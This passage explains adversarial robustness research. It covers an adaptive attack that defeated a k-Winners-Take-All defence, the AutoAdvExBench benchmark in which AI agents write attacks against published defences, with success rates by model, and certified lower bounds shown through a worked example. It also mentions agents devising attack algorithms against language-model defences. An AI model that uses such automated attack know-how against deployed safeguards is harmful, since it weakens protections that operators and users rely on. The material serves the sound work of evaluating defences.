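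The k-Winners-Take-All defence keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are kept, so the loss changes abruptly and its gradient is accurate only over a very small distance. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient at 20,000 random points around the image for each of 100 steps. This reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%. AutoAttack had reduced a similar model's accuracy to 18.50%. The adaptive attack needed about four million passes per image, roughly 400 times AutoAttack's maximum.

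### Can AI agents write the attack?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests this claim with AI agents, which are language models that can read files and write and run code. The benchmark has 51 implementations of published defences in their original, often messy code, and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. The agent gets the code and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions of the images within a standard ℓ∞ budget. An attack succeeds if it cuts accuracy to less than half its clean value, which is easier than breaking the defence completely.

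The agent works through four tasks. The table shows the number of the 51 published defences on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed each task. It was the best model on these defences in the first version of the paper.

| Task | Defences |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model on an image | 31 |
| Make the whole computation differentiable | 22 |
| Attack it with FGSM | 13 |
| Attack it with repeated steps | 11 |

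The agents failed most often before any attack began, while trying to get the research code to run in a usable form. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't have. When the gradients were obfuscated, the agents never found the right fix. An attempt on one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model.

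The conference version, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), has higher scores:

| Attacker | Published defences broken | Simplified defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Best group of agents combined | 37% | 87% |

So agents could already automate a good part of this work in 2025, and these scores probably understate what current models can do. Successful attacks on some of the defences had already been published, and a model may have seen them in training, although giving an agent the earlier attack paper didn't noticeably improve its results. In related work on language models, *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents devised attack algorithms that beat more than 30 existing ones, and argues that every test of a defence should include such a search.

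### Certified bounds

Attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Certification gives a lower bound by proving, for individual images, that no perturbation within ε changes the predicted label. If a model misclassifies 45 of 100 images, either unmodified or under attack, and proofs cover 30 of the other 55, its robust accuracy on the 100 images is between 30% and 55%.

The two-value example used earlier for PGD shows how such a proof can work. The margin was

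0.6 − a − 0.2b + ab

Suppose a and b may each change by at most r. Then −a is at least −r, −0.2b is at least −0.2r, and ab is at least −r². The margin is therefore at least

0.6 − 1.2r − r²

which stays positive up to r = 0.38. No attack can succeed below that limit. The true limit is about 0.47, where a = r and b = −r bring the margin to zero. The proof falls short because it assumes the worst for each term separately, and no single choice of a and b is worst for all three.

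In a deep network, this slack can build up from layer to layer, and removing it takes a lot of computation. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that robustness proofs often worked only on networks designed for them. The best uncertified defences at the time had far higher estimated robustness than anyone could prove. Carlini and colleagues still recommend a proof where one is possible, but a proof covers only the images it was computed for.
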